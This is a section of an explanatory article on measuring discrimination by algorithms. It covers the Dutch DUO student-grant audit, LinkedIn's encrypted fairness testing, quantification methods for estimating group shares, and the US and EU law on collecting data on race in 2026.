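The scoring rule classed students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then reviewed the scores by hand and selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often. Even among students the rule had classed as high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often. An audit of the scoring rule alone would have missed most of the disparity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but the working instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for example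 by exempting student houses from visits and treating registration with relatives as a reason to visit.

Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. But when DUO visited, it found misuse among about 60% of these students and 17% of all others. Algorithm Audit attributes the high number of findings largely to excessive checking. Excessive checking explains the number but not the higher rate per visit, which could reflect real misuse, the way staff chose students or bias in the visits. DUO had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which would have been better evidence on misuse but were too small to settle the question.

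The 2019 figures show how much can depend on one category. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be in the high-risk classes, at 0.9 times the rate, yet staff selected them 3.6 times as often. Many students born outside Europe had parents whose address DUO didn't know, so the rule put them in a separate "unknown" class. Only about 40 students in that class were checked, and about 30 of them had a non-European background. Because Statistics Netherlands rounds to the nearest ten, the true share of checked students with that background could be from 57% to 97%. The share among students in the class who weren't selected was 71%, which falls within that range, so the totals aren't precise enough to determine whether staff treated the two groups differently there.

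A Dutch court ruled in October 2024 that evidence from a discriminatory checking process is invalid, according to *DUO CUB*, the auditors' own timeline. DataGuidance reports that the data protection authority found DUO in breach of EU privacy law for distinguishing between students without an objective justification. *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation*, published by DutchNews.nl, reports that about 12,000 students who had home visits will get €500 each and 10,000 who lost grants or faced other sanctions will get €2,000 each, at a total cost of €80 million.

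### Computing on encrypted data

A company without a statistics office to turn to can split the work between two teams so that neither sees everything. Osoba and colleagues describe such a system, which LinkedIn uses to test its ranking models. A testing team holds information on race, and a product team holds the model's scores and outcomes. The procedure, slightly simplified, is:

1. The testing team estimates each member's race probabilities from surname and ZIP code. It adds the survey answers after randomly changing some of them, and lowers very high probabilities slightly so that the survey answers don't stand out.
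2. Each team encrypts the member identifiers with its own key, then with the other team's key. The order of the keys makes no difference, so the same member gets the same code in both tables. The testing team matches the codes without being able to read them, then deletes them.
3. The product team encrypts its outcomes in a form that allows addition and multiplication by a known number. The testing team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds up the results.
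4. The testing team multiplies each group's totals by a secret random number. The product team decrypts them and divides one by the other, which cancels the random number.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of belonging to group B, and outcomes of 1, 0 and 1. The outcomes weighted by these probabilities add up to 1.1, and the probabilities add up to 1.6. Dividing 1.1 by 1.6 gives an estimated average of 69% for group B. If the secret number is 7, both totals are multiplied by 7, so the product team sees 7.7 and 11.2 and gets the same 69%.

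| | Testing team | Product team |
|---|---|---|
| Member identities | Only before encryption | Yes |
| Race probabilities | Yes, but without identities once the tables are joined | Only in encrypted form |
| Outcomes | Only in encrypted form | Yes |
| Group averages | Only in encrypted form, unless the teams arrange otherwise | Yes |

LinkedIn uses randomised response, an old technique that changes some survey answers at random. It keeps 94.7% of answers and replaces the rest with one of the five other categories, so nobody can be sure that a given answer is genuine. The privacy parameter, ε, is 4.5, where a lower value means stronger protection. Osoba and colleagues put this at the high end of what researchers consider a strong guarantee by itself, and they rely mainly on encryption and prompt deletion for protection during a measurement. The random changes also make differences between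 groups look smaller. If group B is 10% of respondents, about 9% of the people then labelled B belong to another group, and a true gap of 20 points would look like 18. An auditor who knows the replacement rate can correct for this on average, but the margin of error will be larger.

LinkedIn reported tests of two ranking systems. For the system that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions. For the system that recommends items, it found no significant difference in quality between six racial groups. The company checked the encrypted arithmetic by running 40,000 invented queries with known answers, and the results were correct to within 0.0003.

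That check covers the arithmetic but not the race probabilities. Most members have no survey answer, so the system relies mainly on weighting by surname and address, which often understates gaps. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members with uninformative names and addresses pull measured disparities towards zero. The reported margins also leave out errors in the probabilities. LinkedIn counts a disparity as significant only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a demanding criterion. Two groups at 50% and 55%, each with a margin of 3 points, have overlapping intervals, but the margin on the 5-point gap is only about 4.2 points, so the gap's interval excludes zero. The two results are therefore weak evidence that no disparity exists.

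Privacy laws in some states also forced LinkedIn to leave out their residents. In the test of recommendations, quality for every group was below 80% of the figure for the full test data, probably because of such exclusions. Testing the software also cost at least ten times as much as it would have for a single team. Encryption doesn't stop someone from running the measurement twice with slightly different members and comparing the results, so LinkedIn also requires legal approval and a minimum number of people for each measurement.

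### Estimating shares without labelling people

An auditor may have a labelled sample from another year or city, with a different mix of groups. Quantification, a branch of machine learning, deals with this difference by estimating what share of a set of people belongs to a group, without deciding which individuals do. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies quantification to fairness audits. The auditor separates the people the policy selected from those it didn't, estimates group B's share of each set, and uses the two shares to calculate each group's selection rate.

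One simple quantification method starts with a model that guesses each person's group and then corrects the totals for its known errors:

true share = (share labelled B − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

Suppose a labelled sample shows that the model gives the label B to 70% of group B and, wrongly, to 20% of group A. In the log, it gives the label to 30% of the 1,000 people whom a service reached and to 45% of the 1,000 it missed. The corrected shares are

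(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 20% and (0.45 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 50%.

The service therefore reached 29% of group B (200 reached, 500 missed) and 62% of group A (800 reached, 500 missed). The gap is 33 points, but counting the model's labels without correction would give only 16. The model is still unreliable for classifying individuals, since more than half of the people reached whom it labelled B belong to group A.

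Fabris and colleagues show that majority labelling and weighting are both special cases of quantification. They compared six methods under five kinds of difficulty, such as a change in the population since the labelled sample was taken, and found that other quantification methods outperformed both. Two methods estimated the disparity precisely but classified individuals badly, so they are less useful to anyone who wants to identify members of a group.

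The correction in this example is right only if the model's error rates are the same in the log as in the labelled sample. If the model mislabelled 25% of group A in the log, group B's share of the people reached would be 11%, not 20%. The auditor can't check the error rates in the log without true group labels for some of the people in it.

### The law in late 2026

US rules on measuring race are most detailed for lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It lets lenders ask when they are testing their own compliance, and it requires them to ask for some of this information on many mortgage applications.

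The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has recently narrowed what such data can be used for. Its rule of 22 April 2026 (*12 CFR Part 1002*), effective 21 July 2026, removes the regulation's "effects test" and states that the act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and that courts and Congress had consistently supported it. Intentional discrimination is still unlawful, so a measured gap may still prompt an investigation, but the gap alone no longer establishes a violation under this regulation.

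Under a second rule, dated 1 May 2026, lenders no longer have to report prices, reasons for denial or detailed racial subcategories for small-business loans. They have until 1 January 2028 to comply, according to the CFPB. Auditors will be able to use the remaining data to compare who gets loans, but not what borrowers pay for them.

The best-known precedent for inferring race is the case against Ally, a large car lender. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department accused Ally of letting dealers add higher interest mark-ups for Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally had no record of borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it from surnames and addresses. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. Critics in the industry and Congress argued that the method miscounted minority borrowers and exaggerated the harm. Because Ally settled, no court tested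 the method at trial. In 2018, Congress overturned the car-loan guidance that the CFPB had issued before the case. The agencies relied on the effects of Ally's policy rather than proof of intent, so the CFPB could not bring the same case under its 2026 rule.

Insurance regulators have come closest to prescribing a proxy. In September 2023, Colorado's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would require life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their first names, surnames and addresses, and to use the estimates to test for racial differences in approvals and premiums. Requiring all insurers to use the same method makes their results comparable, but it also means that they share the method's errors.

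In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but, as Holstege and colleagues point out, not age or gender. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process restricted data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if they can't do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Providers must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

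These conditions suit a company testing its own product better than they suit an outside auditor or a city that bought the software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk, so an auditor needs to check which version is in force. Simple scoring rules like DUO's may fall outside the exception, because the act's recitals exclude systems based only on rules that people wrote. Linkage by a statistics office largely avoids the problem, because the agency never receives data on anyone's origin.

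### Whether to collect at all

People have good reasons not to want an agency to know their race or religion. Osoba and colleagues note that people could be re-identified or the data later used to discriminate, and that these harms fall hardest on the groups an audit is meant to protect. Totals can be dangerous too. In 1942, the US Census Bureau supplied small-area tables that helped the army round up Japanese Americans for internment. The Dutch figures show that 66% of students aged 23 or 24 at the lowest vocational level have a non-European background, which would help anyone who wanted to target that group without naming it.

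Misclassification is a separate objection. Fabris and colleagues warn that assigning people to groups from the outside can be harmful in itself, that proxies can reinforce stereotypes, and that fixed categories leave out people who don't fit them. Categories also change over time, and US federal agencies have until March 2029 to add a Middle Eastern or North African category, whose members had no separate category in the older data. In the Dutch audit, students whose grandparents were migrants counted as Dutch, so any discrimination against them stayed hidden. Across the EU, the relevant distinction may be migration status in one country and Roma descent in another. Osoba and colleagues doubt that a measurement means much if people don't agree on what the group is.

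The main argument for collection is that agencies don't correct disparities they haven't measured. DUO's scoring rule ran for more than ten years and affected over 350,000 students before anyone established its effect on students with a migration background. But the government didn't need exact data to act. Journalists had raised the alarm without them, and the government first apologised on 1 March 2024, two months before Statistics Netherlands delivered its figures. A Dutch state commission has since recommended that agencies stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026), and an agency can follow that advice without measuring disparities.

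An agency that has to keep choosing whom to inspect or which street to repair first can't avoid the question that way. Its best option is often to have an office that already holds the records do a single count, which creates less risk than keeping a permanent race column in the agency's own log. In the Dutch case, such a count was enough to show that the disparity grew most after the algorithm had finished, when staff chose whom to visit.
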